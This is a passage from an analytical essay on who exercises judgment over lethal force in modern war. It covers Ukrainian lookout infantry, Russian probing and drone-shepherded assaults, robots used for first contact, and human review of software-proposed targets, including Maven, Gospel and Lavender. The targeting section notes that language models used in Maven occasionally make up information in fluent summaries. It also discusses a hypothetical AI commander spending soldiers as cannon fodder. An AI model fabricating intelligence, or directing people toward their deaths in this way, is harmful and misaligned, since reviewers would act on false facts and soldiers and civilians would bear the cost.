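The order makes sense in terms of likely losses, because a rifleman who shoots two passing Russians may lose his position and his life, while a drone can kill the same two men without giving him away. But drones miss some of the Russians he lets pass, who can end up two to five kilometres behind him. Drone crews must then hunt them on top of their usual work, according to the Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for July 28-August 1, 2025* (2025), which summarized Lee and fellow analyst Michael Kofman's account of a trip to the front.

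The infantryman must still judge when he "has to" shoot, usually in terrible conditions. Khani, a soldier of the 93rd Mechanized Brigade, described the routine to the Kyiv Independent. Russian drones attack the position first, sometimes with gas. When it goes quiet, usually two Russians come to clear the position, the Ukrainians hear their voices, and a firefight begins. Lee met one man whose group had to fight six Russians who got into their position.

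### Fewer soldiers, longer stays

Lee's figures from 2026 are easiest to read beside the account that he and Kofman gave in mid-2025.

| | Lee and Kofman, 2025 | Lee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian infantry per kilometre of front | Six to eight in some sectors | About five or six on average, perhaps fewer |
| Distance between positions | Large gaps | 500 metres to a kilometre |
| Orders | Often to let Russians pass and report them | To report, and shoot only if forced or within 20 to 30 metres |
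| Causes of casualties | Drones, over 80 percent | Small arms, about 2 percent in one corps |

The infantry's orders had hardly changed since the summer of 2025, so the role was already established by then. But soldiers were now spread more thinly, and the low density that Lee and Kofman had found in some sectors had become about average. By the military standards that the Conflict Intelligence Team cites, half a battalion should hold each kilometre.

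These numbers are estimates given in conversation, and other estimates differ. Commanders told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that a dozen or fewer soldiers per kilometre was common. The 2 percent figure comes from the head surgeon of the 7th Corps, which holds the front around Pokrovsk, and he may not see men who die at their positions. The shift toward drones is still clear enough. Lee had earlier told ChinaTalk that one brigade commander attributed 90 percent of casualties to artillery in the summer of 2023 and 80 percent to drones two years later.

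The front is empty partly because drones make it suicidal to put thirty men in one trench, and partly because Ukraine lacks the men. Trench Art put the shortage at around 100,000 trained infantry. Several battalion commanders told the Kyiv Independent that they had fewer than ten combat-ready infantrymen, and one was filling positions with drivers, artillerymen and cooks. An army with plenty of infantry might have given its soldiers a different role against the same drones.

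The few soldiers there stay for a long time, mainly because moving is more dangerous than staying. In some brigades the minimum is three months, Lee said, and many men stay for six or nine. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* (2026), the commander of the 7th Corps said the kill zone, the belt in which drones can find and strike almost anything that moves, extends 20 to 25 kilometres on each side of the front. Soldiers may have to walk that far to reach their positions. Drones bring almost all their food, water and ammunition, though Russian drones may destroy a delivery.

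In April 2026, relatives of soldiers in one unit said the men had resorted to drinking rainwater (Peleschuk, 2026, *Ukraine’s army chief shakes up troop rotations after outcry*). Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, ordered that nobody spend more than 60 days at a position. In June, an official at the military ombudsman's office said units were not carrying out the order (Radio Svoboda, *«Просто неможливо»*, or "simply impossible"). By July, Syrskyi was reporting that 72 percent of rotations had been carried out, with about 20 soldiers still at forward positions after more than 200 days (Radio Svoboda, *Сирський заявив про 72% ротацій*). Kostiantyn Vlasenko spent 491 days at one position and amputated his own foot before a heavy drone carried him out (UNITED24 Media, *Surrounded by Russian Forces, Ukrainian Soldier Survives 491 Days Before Drone Rescue*).

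Such stays are cruel, and they probably also make soldiers worse lookouts. Lee cited a study he had heard about from the ombudsman, which found that soldiers lose their effectiveness after about 40 days at the front and stop caring much about their own survival. One infantryman Lee asked thought he was still effective, but said he slept only a couple of hours a night.

### Two positions near Kotlyne

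*The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (Maurin, 2026) describes the defence of a tree line near Kotlyne, a village a few kilometres west of Pokrovsk, and shows in unusual detail what a few hidden men can do. Édouard Maurin, a French writer, served there in a platoon of foreign volunteers. When the platoon entered the tree line on 5 January 2025, Russian troops were already in it.

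The Ukrainians had two positions among the trees. One, called HOMAR, was an open trench 80 metres long and 30 wide, with a couple of bunkers and wooden firing slits. The first soldiers to hold it had suffered heavy losses. Maurin's platoon sent in eight men, who were all out of action in less than 24 hours, and then four more, who lasted less than ten minutes.

The other position, CRAB, was a few hundred metres away. It was two holes in the undergrowth, with three riflemen in each. They had two radios, ponchos that hid their body heat, and suppressors on their rifles, and a drone brought them ammunition and water. Outnumbered about eight to one, they held out for ten days against the same assault and inflicted dozens of casualties, while drones and artillery hit the Russians they had pinned down. The open trench at HOMAR was about as deadly for the Russians as it had been for the Ukrainians,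 who destroyed the Russian infantry that later occupied it.

Maurin calls what the six men achieved "residual presence", which a force has when it can keep a foothold in contested or enemy-held ground long enough to do four things: access, observe, communicate and act. The men of CRAB got into a wood that DeepState, a widely used online map of the war, had already marked as Russian. They watched the Russians from inside the wood, reported by radio, and either called in fire or used their rifles. They didn't need to hold a continuous line to do this.

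He considers the command post central to this arrangement. The units that survived at Kotlyne had commanders who saw the drone footage and could quickly pass on what it showed. Companies that could talk only to headquarters, and not to each other, became isolated and sometimes came under friendly fire.

Maurin says that two positions in one 12-day engagement, one a success and the other a failure, do not establish a doctrine or demonstrate a way to stop an advance. The Russians also knew HOMAR's location beforehand, so its fall can't be blamed on the open top alone. The heat signature that mattered most in January 2025 may matter less as drones carry better recognition software.

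CRAB is also an imperfect model for the lookout's role, because it is better evidence for hiding than for holding fire. Its men shot at the Russians repeatedly, and they might have done much less damage if they had been strictly ordered to wait until the enemy was 20 metres away.

Engineers have drawn a similar lesson about hiding. ICDS's *Russia's War in Ukraine*, a September 2025 brief from an Estonian think tank, recommends replacing strongpoints for 30 to 100 soldiers with scattered positions for three to eight, and says combat commanders want at least half of all positions to be decoys. It also warns that fortifications can trap the people inside them without good surveillance and a quick response. Lookouts therefore rely on drone teams to keep them alive as well as to carry out strikes.

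### When reporting becomes the main task

Armies have long wanted infantrymen to report what they see. During the Iraq war the US Army made this a slogan, "Every Soldier is a Sensor", and trained ordinary troops to notice and report details an intelligence officer might want. A patrol that walked the same street each morning might notice that a shop had closed or that someone had dug up the kerb. The standard report format, SALUTE, covers size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment.

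For the American soldiers, reporting was an extra duty. A patrol could also stop, question a shopkeeper, search the kerb, detain someone or shoot. Its report usually went to analysts, who might take days to interpret it. A Ukrainian lookout can hardly leave his hole, and has mainly a radio and a rifle that he should avoid using. A drone may strike a target minutes after he reports it.

Specialist scouts have moved the other way. Reconnaissance soldiers of Ukraine's 60th Mechanized Brigade once lay near Russian positions for hours or days to learn things like when ammunition arrived. Now they ambush infiltrators and clear houses, their commander says in *Survival is 'just a bonus'* (Terajima, 2026). Drones took over much of the scouts' watching, the line infantry took on the rest, and the scouts took on some of the infantry's fighting.

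### Civilians who report by phone

Ukrainian civilians do similar work with their phones. In March 2022 the Ministry of Digital Transformation opened a chatbot, eVorog ("e-Enemy"), for reporting Russian troops and vehicles. ePPO, an app for reporting missiles and drones, followed that October. An ePPO user selects the type of object, points the phone at it and presses a button, and the app sends the location and direction to the air defences. Users of both services identify themselves through Diia, the government's digital identity service, which makes it harder for Russians to send false reports.

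A civilian who reports what he sees might lose legal protection by doing so, while a soldier loses none because the enemy may lawfully attack him anyway. Additional Protocol I protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects from attack. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. And the act's objective purpose, whatever the person's private motives, must be to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

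Someone who reports the position of a Russian column so that artillery can hit it probably meets all three. The guidance gives the very similar example of a person in a restaurant who phones targeting information to an attacking air force. Reports of incoming missiles are harder to classify, because the user presses the same button however the report is used. A report that only sends the neighbours to a shelter harms no military operation, but one that helps a crew shoot the missile down arguably does.

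Legally, the civilian may be targeted only while taking part in hostilities, which may last only seconds, and an attacker would still have to consider the other people in the restaurant. A soldier who finds the app on someone's phone in an occupied town may not apply these limits. Governments that invite civilians to report should at least warn them of that risk.

### What reaches the person who strikes

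A lookout may know facts that determine whether a strike is lawful. He may hear a man shouting that he wants to surrender, or groaning after an earlier strike, or know that an old couple still lives in one of the houses. The law forbids attacking people who clearly surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, as long as they do nothing hostile.

Drone video often lacks detail. In 2025 the Washington Monthly published Tamar Jacoby's account of a visit to a company post of the Khartia brigade, where officers planned supply routes using 16 drone feeds. The deputy commander pointed to a fuzzy spot on one feed and joked that it was a person from the Russian Federation. Moments later a drone killed the man. The officers were not flying the drones, and the pilot may have had a sharper picture, but nobody could tell from a fuzzy spot whether the man was wounded or trying to surrender.

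Being close to the enemy helps infantry spot threats and take prisoners, but it leaves them very little time to react. Terajima reports that drones had just zeroed in on a house in an abandoned village when a Russian soldier came out, claiming to surrender, and pulled out a grenade. The Ukrainian reconnaissance team in front of him saw it and shot him within seconds. If he had come out empty-handed, the team could have taken him prisoner, which a drone crew would find much harder. A lookout in a dugout 300 metres away probably couldn't have shot him in time or taken him prisoner.

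Lookouts have few ways to report what they see. The commander of Khani's battalion said that a radio is the only way to communicate from such positions. Soldiers can sometimes reach the drone pilot directly, and Lee knew some who talked to one over Google Meet during a firefight. The infantrymen in the Kyiv Independent's account describe reporting and fighting, but none describes calling off a strike.

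Bad news does not always reach headquarters either. After relatives of soldiers in the 14th Brigade complained of eight months without regular food and water, the General Staff dismissed the brigade and corps commanders for hiding the real situation, according to ВолиньPost's *Командири мають знаходити можливості для ротацій на фронті раз на 60 днів*. If headquarters can fail to learn that its own soldiers lack food and water, it can easily miss that a Russian soldier in the tree line is wounded.

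The drone team may well judge better than the infantryman whether to shoot. A frightened infantryman who hears voices 20 metres away has to shoot or risk dying. The pilot is in less immediate danger, can circle and look again, and may have a thermal camera and a colleague beside him, so he can sometimes wait when the infantryman could not.

The lookout can also give the team information that did not come from a machine, which it otherwise lacks. Lee described the Hornet, an attack drone whose software draws boxes around the kinds of target its operator has asked for, with some false positives. If a similar drone's software marked a figure in the trees, a lookout could confirm the target after seeing the person's rifle and uniform, or tell the team that the person was a farmer.

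A lookout's report helps the drone team identify a target only if it is specific. If the lookout reports "movement in the tree line" and the software draws a box on the screen, the team may take these as two confirmations of a Russian soldier, although neither the lookout nor the software has identified anyone. The report may even make the team more likely to see a Russian, because a comrade has led them to expect one.

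### Whether infantry still hold the ground

Many Ukrainians would object to calling these soldiers sensors. Serafim Hordiienko, who fought as a mortarman before he moved to drones, argued in Euromaidan Press' *They find a sword, we find a shield* that drones can watch and strike but cannot occupy territory, so armies will need infantry as long as wars are about territory. Lee largely agrees, and none of the brigades he has talked to thinks it has enough infantry.

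In Operation Vivaldi, the Ukrainian counteroffensive near Lyman in 2026, commanders wanted to rely mainly on FPV drones. But drones could not always reach Russians deep underground, so soldiers went from house to house with flashlights, spending about 20 minutes on each. The 3rd Army Corps, which led the operation, plans to replace roughly 30 percent of its infantry with ground robots by the end of 2026. Other officers have called full replacement an eventual goal.

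It is less clear what ground a hidden lookout holds. Lee has asked how real the front line is if infantry let Russians walk past, and said he was not sure how to describe the infantry's role. Some of the front is emptier than maps suggest, because commanders short of men sometimes mark positions that nobody occupies. Serhii Churikov, an infantry officer, complained that the army put soldiers in the kill zone just to mark territory as its own, which requires only their presence.

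Hordiienko is probably right that armies can't do without infantry yet, but a soldier can be indispensable while making few decisions. Ruslan, an infantryman who spent 146 days in a dugout east of Kostiantynivka, told the Kyiv Independent that "you can go crazy" wondering why you are sitting there, but that he and his comrades knew they were essential.

Judged by the five conditions of judgment, the lookout does well on independent information because he sees and hears the target himself. He often has enough time to decide what to report, though only seconds if Russians reach his position. His competence rises and then falls. One battalion commander said that a new man understands the terrain and the drones by about the fifth day, but by the fortieth may be too worn out to use what he has learned. He has little formal freedom to refuse, though in practice he could keep quiet about a wounded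 man crawling away and nobody would know. His silence saves the man only if no drone finds him. After reporting someone, he can stop the strike only if his radio call reaches the pilot in time and the pilot listens. He therefore exercises judgment over how he uses his rifle and what he reports, but seldom over what the drone does.

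## Soldiers used to draw fire

Ukrainian lookouts hold their fire partly because some of the Russians walking towards them are there to draw it. People often call such men decoys, but they use that word for three things. A decoy in the strict sense misleads the enemy about where forces are. It can be a plywood howitzer or an empty dugout, and it stops working once the enemy sees through it. A probe is a soldier or small group whose advance makes the enemy shoot and so reveal his positions. The enemy may know what the probe is for and still have to shoot, because otherwise the probe keeps coming. A high-value target, such as a drone pilot, does not want to attract fire, but the enemy hunts him because machines depend on him.

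In Ukraine, the probes sent to draw enemy fire have mostly been soldiers, because a probe has to be something the enemy will shoot at. By contrast, an army can build decoys out of plywood and would gladly keep its drone pilots out of sight.

### How a Russian probing attack works

Drones find most things that move, but they often miss soldiers who stay still in cellars. Russian forces locate these defenders by sending other soldiers forward to draw their fire. RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a February 2025 report by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, describes the method. Sections of about eight poorly trained soldiers advance on the Ukrainian line one after another, kept moving by threats from their own side. Whenever the defenders shoot, the Russians record where the fire came from. They then strike those positions with artillery, drones and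 glide bombs, which aircraft release from well behind the front. Better troops attack only after these strikes.

Suppose a Ukrainian machine-gunner in a cellar sees eight Russian soldiers crossing a field. If he opens fire at 300 metres, he may hit four and drive off the rest, but the Russians will then know which cellar he is in, and a glide bomb may arrive within the hour. If he stays silent, the eight may get into the houses behind him. The probe works because both choices put him at risk, and it works whether or not the eight survive.

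The method also gives the Russians better evidence that a target is military than recognition software does, because a position that has just fired at them is almost certainly military. The officer who orders the strike would still have to find out whether civilians are sheltering nearby.

### Smaller groups, deeper behind the line

Rob Lee told ChinaTalk that by 2026 the Russians preferred to infiltrate with one or two men at a time. Such small groups are harder to spot than a section, and Ukrainian infantry under orders to hold fire may let them pass. The men then dig in among trees or find a basement behind the Ukrainian positions. In winter they more or less need a basement, because the trees are bare, the cold can kill them, and warm bodies stand out on thermal cameras.

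RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, described the wider pattern that emerged in 2025, in which Russian drones cut the roads that supply the front, infiltrators slip through, and many small groups attack at once. This let the Russians advance slowly and unevenly towards Pokrovsk, Oleksandrivka and Huliaipole that autumn, taking 8.8 square kilometres a day in October, about 21 in November and 15 in December.

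An infiltrator wants to avoid drawing fire, but he may help the Russians locate a Ukrainian drone crew even if he dies without seeing a Ukrainian. The Ukrainians usually have to launch a drone to kill him, and Russian reconnaissance drones look for the launch sites. If the Russians find one, they often hit it with glide bombs or artillery.

Lee thinks this is a poor way to fight. He believes the Russians adopted the Wagner mercenary group's tactics across their whole army, treating infantrymen as expendable and investing little in them, and could achieve much more with better-trained men. The method also often fails. One Ukrainian battalion commander told Lee that for a month his drones had killed every Russian who tried to reach his line.

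### Drones that guide and coerce the infantry

Besides watching for Ukrainians who shoot, Russian drones show the infantry where to go. According to the journalist David Axe (2025), in *Russian Infantry Are Now Carrying Their Own Drones Into Combat*, a pilot in a basement or dugout usually flies a small surveillance drone with a range of about nine miles. The video goes to a battalion or brigade headquarters, where officers radio directions to the men on the ground. A group that walks beyond the drone's range can get lost or run into an ambush. In December 2025, a Ukrainian drone operator who writes as Kriegsforscher said he had, for the first time, seen Russian drone operators walking with an infiltration group, which would let the group keep its own view from above.

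Officers can use the same view to check that the men obey. In Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops use drones as shepherds for infantry on Pokrovsk front*, Maksym Bakulin, press officer of Ukraine's 14th National Guard Brigade, described the drones as shepherds. Russian drones drop packages to the soldiers, partly to see whether the soldiers get them and what condition the men are in. Commanders do not take a soldier's word that he is hurt. In one intercepted exchange, a soldier reported that he was wounded and was told to go forward.

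Bakulin's job is to make the enemy look bad, and one intercept does not establish how often this happens, but his account fits the threats that Watling and Reynolds describe. He added that fog and strong wind ground the drones and weaken the attacks, because the infantry can do little without drones.

Human commanders direct these operations. A person flies the drone, others watch its video, and an officer decides whether a wounded man must keep walking. Officers once had to be near a frightened soldier, or trust someone who was, to know whether he was still advancing. With a drone, an officer can check from a basement 14 kilometres away.

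### The minotaur argument

A soldier who walks where the radio tells him to might not notice if software took over from the officer at the other end. Sparrow and Henschke, who expect human-machine teams to become minotaurs with a machine as the head and people as the body, think that something like this will happen. Their argument has four premises:

1. Software is already better at much of the thinking that war requires than robots are at the physical work. Early AI researchers expected thinking to be the hard part, but machines learned chess long before they could cross rough ground or handle unfamiliar objects.
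2. This gap will last for the foreseeable future, so armies will be able to replace the people who choose targets and set priorities before they can replace those who load guns and clear buildings.
3. Soldiers will come to obey software that formally only advises them. It draws on more sensors than they have and is usually right, so anyone who overrules it may endanger his comrades.
4. Armies will have little choice. As combat speeds up, a force that lets machines direct it will beat one that waits for people to decide.

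People will therefore increasingly do physical work at a machine's direction. Sparrow and Henschke would even count many autonomous weapons as minotaurs, because people have to load, repair and maintain them.

The first premise is weaker than it looks about choosing targets. Sparrow and Henschke argue that the setting often makes the choice easy, since in some areas every enemy tank or submarine may be a legitimate target, and software can tell tanks from civilian objects. That is plausible for submarines, but the setting helps much less in deciding whether to attack a man who walks out of a village house and may want to surrender.

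The Russian assaults support the part of the minotaur comparison that concerns human bodies. Men go forward because they can climb through a ruined house or lie in a ditch, which hardly any robot can do, while other people watch from a distance and tell them where to walk. But an officer gives the orders, so the assaults are no evidence that machines have taken command. They do suggest that a machine could take over part of the officer's work without much reorganisation, because he already sees his men on a screen and sends them short instructions.

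One of Sparrow and Henschke's worries is that an AI general might use people as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more powerful unmanned system. Russian officers already do something similar when they send men forward to draw fire so that drones and bombs have targets. Sparrow and Henschke also considered two philosophical objections to machine command. One, based on Immanuel Kant's ethics, is that a machine cannot respect a soldier as more than a tool. The other, from the republican tradition in political thought, is that a machine's power over a soldier is arbitrary because a machine cannot give and answer reasons. They wrote that both objections have merit, but that human officers also order soldiers to their deaths, sometimes for reasons those soldiers would not accept.

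The assaults are harder to reconcile with the moral case for minotaurs, which is that machine direction would keep more soldiers alive. A commander with a view from above can steer a soldier around an ambush or force him on when he is bleeding. The choice depends on how much the commander values him. Under machine direction, it would depend on how much weight people gave the soldier's life when they set the machine's goals.

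Paul Scharre replied to the argument when he debated Sparrow on an Army War College podcast, *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (2023). He agreed that physical work is hard for machines, and he called the minotaur "kind of creepy". But he argued that people choose how to use a technology. China and the United States, for example, use facial recognition very differently. So armies should ask which tasks only people ought to do, even where machines could do them. He also thought armies would be slow to hand over command. A former defense secretary had called AI his top priority, yet it received about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Officers are also reluctant to give up decisions about force because they see them as the essence of their profession.

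Sparrow responded on the podcast that machines can take over without anyone formally deciding that they should. He said soldiers will quickly adopt whatever keeps them alive, including software that assesses threats and picks targets. He also thought few people would enlist as "fodder for the machines".

Scharre is right that the technology doesn't make the outcome inevitable. But the slowness he observed in 2023 is less reassuring now that the Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command. Professional pride mainly protects the decisions that officers make, and a private ordered to cross a field has few decisions to lose. Sparrow's recruitment problem would restrain an army of volunteers much more than one that can threaten its men.

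### Robots for first contact

The US Army wants machines to take over the task that Russia gives to its worst-trained men. *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (Judson, 2023) quotes General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, telling soldiers, "We should never again trade blood for first contact." He gave the example of a river crossing, where an army shouldn't use the men on the assault bridge to find out where the enemy is. In Defense One's *The Army wants AI to take physical risk off of its soldiers* (2025), he described another version of the centaur, in which robots would clear buildings and lay explosive charges, leaving soldiers more room for "values-based" decisions.

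Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told The Washington Times (2026) that the Army was "trading blood for steel", with the steel on its own side and the blood on the enemy's. A recent demonstration involved breaching, which means opening a path through mines, wire and earth banks under fire. An uncrewed vehicle towed a cable of explosives to an earth bank and fired it across to blast a path, while a small drone spread smoke to hide the work. Soldiers at Fort Bragg tested unmanned systems for the same job in August (Oliverio, 2026, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*). The Army planned to field its first platoon of soldiers and robots in fiscal 2027, which began in October (Shephard Media, *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*).

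A robot can work as a decoy or a probe. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) describes robotic combat vehicles that scout ahead and can also serve as decoys to protect soldiers from enemy fire. A probe, though, has to seem worth shooting at. A defender who recognises a cheap, unarmed machine can let it pass and keep his position secret. The Army may therefore have to arm its probes or send too many for the defender to ignore.

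For now, operating robots also takes a lot of people. In a July 2024 exercise, an American platoon steered four robotic vehicles from two control vehicles and found that it needed a third control vehicle. An Army colonel told Lacdan that in some cases there were two soldiers for each robot. The Army hopes eventually to have one soldier control many robots.

Ukraine has gone further because it is short of infantry. Its ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) lists their tasks, which include bringing food and ammunition forward, carrying the wounded back, and laying or clearing mines. Soldiers used to risk their lives doing all of this. The second premise of the minotaur argument therefore needs some qualification. Robots remain clumsy, but they can carry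 water along a track, which is part of the physical work Sparrow and Henschke expected people to keep.

Robots may also have carried out an assault by themselves. On 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had, for the first time in the war, captured a Russian position using only ground robots and drones. He said that the Russians there had surrendered and that Ukraine had lost nobody, but he did not name the operation. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* suggested it was an attack north of Kharkiv in December 2025, in which the Khartiia brigade used 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground robots. Russian FPV drones attacked the robots on the way.

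Experts who spoke to The Moscow Times considered the announcement mainly a PR move. RAND's commentary took it more seriously but warned against reading too much into it. Most ground robots run on wheels or tracks, and "not all enemy strongpoints are built at the end of paved driveways". People drive most of them by radio, which the enemy can jam, or through a fibre-optic cable, which limits range and can break. Their autonomy mostly consists of functions such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen. Lee agreed that ground robots were "not there yet" as a replacement for infantry who take and hold ground.

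Still, if the attack went roughly as Zelensky described it, it matched the Army's slogan: Ukraine took a position and prisoners without exposing any infantry to Russian fire, and the soldiers operating the machines still made the decisions, including whether to accept the surrender.

### Why both sides hunt drone crews

Soldiers who operate robots from a distance avoid the first shots, but the enemy then has a reason to look for them. Defense One's *In a Robot War, Kill the Humans* predicted this in August 2020. If robots are cheap, an army that loses one loses only a little money. Losing the people who operate and maintain them hurts it much more, because they take a long time to recruit and train. The article predicted attacks on repair crews and robot factories for the same reason.

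The prediction has held up well. Drones now inflict most of the casualties in Ukraine, so an attacker crossing a field has to deal with the drone crew behind it. A battalion commander near Kostiantynivka told Lee that most Russian fire there targets logistics or drone teams. The Russians use artillery mainly against the crews and much less against infantry, who aren't what stops an advance.

The infiltrators take part in this hunt. They are often sent about five kilometres behind the front to find and shoot the crews that fly Mavics. Crews are usually better at flying than at close combat, so some Ukrainian units attach one or two infantrymen to a Mavic team as guards. Lee said Ukraine still keeps men in holes at the front mainly because "you need someone in front of your UAV teams".

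In the summer of 2026, a group of Russians reportedly slipped ten kilometres behind the line into the town of Druzhkivka, where they captured and executed three or four unarmed drone operators. According to Trench Art, the analyst AMK Mapping suggested that glide bombs had driven Ukrainian crews out of a nearby village, and that the Russians had probably watched them leave and sent infiltrators to their new position. Drone pilots are lawful targets, but killing them after capture is a war crime.

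These cases all involve Russians hunting Ukrainians, but the same reasoning applies in reverse. Justin Mc, who appeared with Lee on ChinaTalk, said the Mavic teams are both armies' most important capability and their core vulnerability. Lee suggested drawing the front line by the positions of each side's drone teams, because the infantry positions are so mixed up.

Attacks on drone crews affect who makes decisions about force, because those crews often exercise judgment. A crew that expects a glide bomb has less time to check a target again, and an army that keeps losing pilots has another reason to want drones that don't need them.

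### The man who goes forward and the commander who sends him

The soldier in a probing attack meets almost none of the five conditions of judgment. He has some independent information because he can see the ground in front of him, but the officer watching from above usually sees more. The attack doesn't require him to know that his job is to draw fire, and it may go more smoothly if he doesn't. He has had little training, and he has little time once the shooting starts. His own side threatens him if he refuses, and may be using a drone to see whether he moves.

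A soldier used to draw fire can refuse, but his refusal has limited effect. He can stop advancing by hiding in a ditch when fog grounds the drones, or by surrendering, as the Russians did to the robots, but another section follows and the attack continues without him. He may also decide when to fire his rifle, but the job his commander gave him is to draw fire, and he does that whether or not he shoots, even if he dies in the first minute.

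A battalion commander is much better placed. He has drone video as well as radio reports, and often has time to compare them. He can learn from one failed attack before ordering the next, and if he calls a section back, the men will presumably obey. He chooses who goes, when, and by what route. Once the defenders have revealed themselves, he or another officer decides what to strike. These are all judgments about the use of force, even when he makes them badly. The law of armed conflict restricts what he may do to civilians and to the enemy, but it sets few limits on how he risks the lives of his own men.

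A commander often isn't free to refuse to attack. Lee said that superiors constantly give Russian units unrealistic deadlines for capturing villages, and he traced the pressure up to Vladimir Putin, who does not allow honest appraisals. Commanders who have fallen behind cannot spend a month preparing an attack, so they keep sending men forward. Superiors who see much less of the field are then deciding whether to attack at all. A commander who cannot take the village in time may lie about it, or send one man ahead to film a flag there.

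## Staff who approve machine-generated targets

Staff officers in an air campaign accept or reject targets that software proposes. They often see much less of what they attack than a battalion commander who has a drone over the field he sends men across. Governments rely heavily on this role when they promise that people remain in charge.

### From raw data to an approved target

The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, when analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that more than 50,000 people use the platform, from operators in the field up to the president (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). His position gives him some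 interest in presenting it favorably.

In a hypothetical case, a targeting system uses satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted signals, commercial data and old intelligence files to assess a warehouse on the edge of a port city. A recognition model finds six trucks in the yard and labels them as military. The software matches the location to a file that lists the warehouse as a missile depot. An analyst accepts the match and nominates the warehouse as a target.

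KTVZ, an Oregon television station, described a video in which Stanley showed how Maven moves detections into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. He said people used to move them by hand between eight or nine systems.

Next the software ranks the suspected missile depot against other targets. The ranking follows priorities that someone has set, such as missiles before barracks, or targets that may soon move before those that can't. A high rank therefore reflects how much the commander wants to hit a missile depot and is not evidence that the warehouse is one.

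The reviewer sees the result on a map. In the version of Maven that journalists described in 2024, yellow outlines marked potential targets, and blue ones marked friendly forces or no-strike zones. The military has since added language models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) notes that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven. So a reviewer may also have a written summary. Such models occasionally make up information or citations, which a reviewer has little reason to suspect in a fluent summary.

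The person approving a target can check other sources, though how many depends mostly on the time available. They could open the original satellite picture and look at its date, ask for a newer one, call an analyst who knows the city, or look at an online map. American joint doctrine also requires two checks before approval, called vetting and validation. Intelligence analysts vet the target by examining whether it is what its file describes. Staff then validate it by examining whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Planners also keep a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals.

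Checks on a target can easily share a source. If a depot closed four years ago and nobody updated the file, the vetting analyst and the language model may both rely on the same old entry. Maven, which Stanley praised as a "single-pane-of-glass" for decision-makers, is surely easier to use than eight separate systems, but an analyst using all eight might occasionally have noticed that two of them disagreed.

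A commander with authority over that kind of target usually signs the approval, rather than the reviewer, and does so on a lawyer's advice. Summers (2026) explained in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that British targeting also involves a policy adviser. The lawyer advises on whether a strike would be lawful, and the policy adviser on whether it should go ahead. A lawful strike on the warehouse might still anger a neighbouring state whose help the coalition needs. No fixed rule settles whether to go ahead, and a ranked list of targets does not address the question.

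The records left afterwards are a target file and some log of approvals. The log can show that an officer approved a depot as a target at 10:14, but not whether he looked at the image of it. Working out why the software proposed the depot is harder. The Brennan Center, a New York law and policy institute, points out that even the military has difficulty inspecting proprietary targeting algorithms for hidden biases.

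According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, there is little point in using targeting software if a reviewer has to redo its work, and little point in having a reviewer who doesn't. The article argues that at the speed of an operation, the reviewer can manage only a sanity check, which can catch an entry that looks nothing like a target but can't verify the reasoning that produced the list.

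Checking an answer often takes far less work than producing it, so the dilemma is somewhat oversimplified. Finding a depot may take thousands of hours of intercepts, but a reviewer may need only half a minute to see a playground in its yard, provided they have a recent photograph.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military has used at least two systems that propose targets. One of them, Gospel, reviews surveillance data and recommends buildings and equipment to an analyst, who can forward or reject each recommendation. In earlier wars, the air force ran out of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 in a day, and that forces attacked about half of those. It is unclear whether reviewers rejected the other half or the military had too few aircraft to attack them.

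Lavender is an AI system that reportedly marks people as potential targets. Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that it marked 37,000 people at its peak.

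About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had classified 90 percent of them correctly. The army then approved general use of its lists. If the 10 percent error rate held across all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people had no real link to a militant group, or only a loose one. This figure is only an illustration, because the sample may not have been typical and the army did not attack everyone on the list.

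One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Reviewers used that time mainly to check that the target was a man, since the militant groups have no women in their armed wings. This would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a brother or son to whom a militant had given his phone, another error the sources described.

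Reviewing 60 targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, so the number of targets alone did not force the officer to be so quick, even if he had many other duties. The sources described heavy pressure from above for more targets, and the army had little reason to want slower reviews because it had already decided the list was good enough.

The mistakes mattered more because the army permitted so much civilian harm. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks it allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender had marked. The sources said it several times allowed more than 100 for a senior commander. Another program signalled when a marked man had come home, so his family was often there too. The reviewer who had 20 seconds to approve a name did not set these limits, but he knew how the army would use the names he approved.

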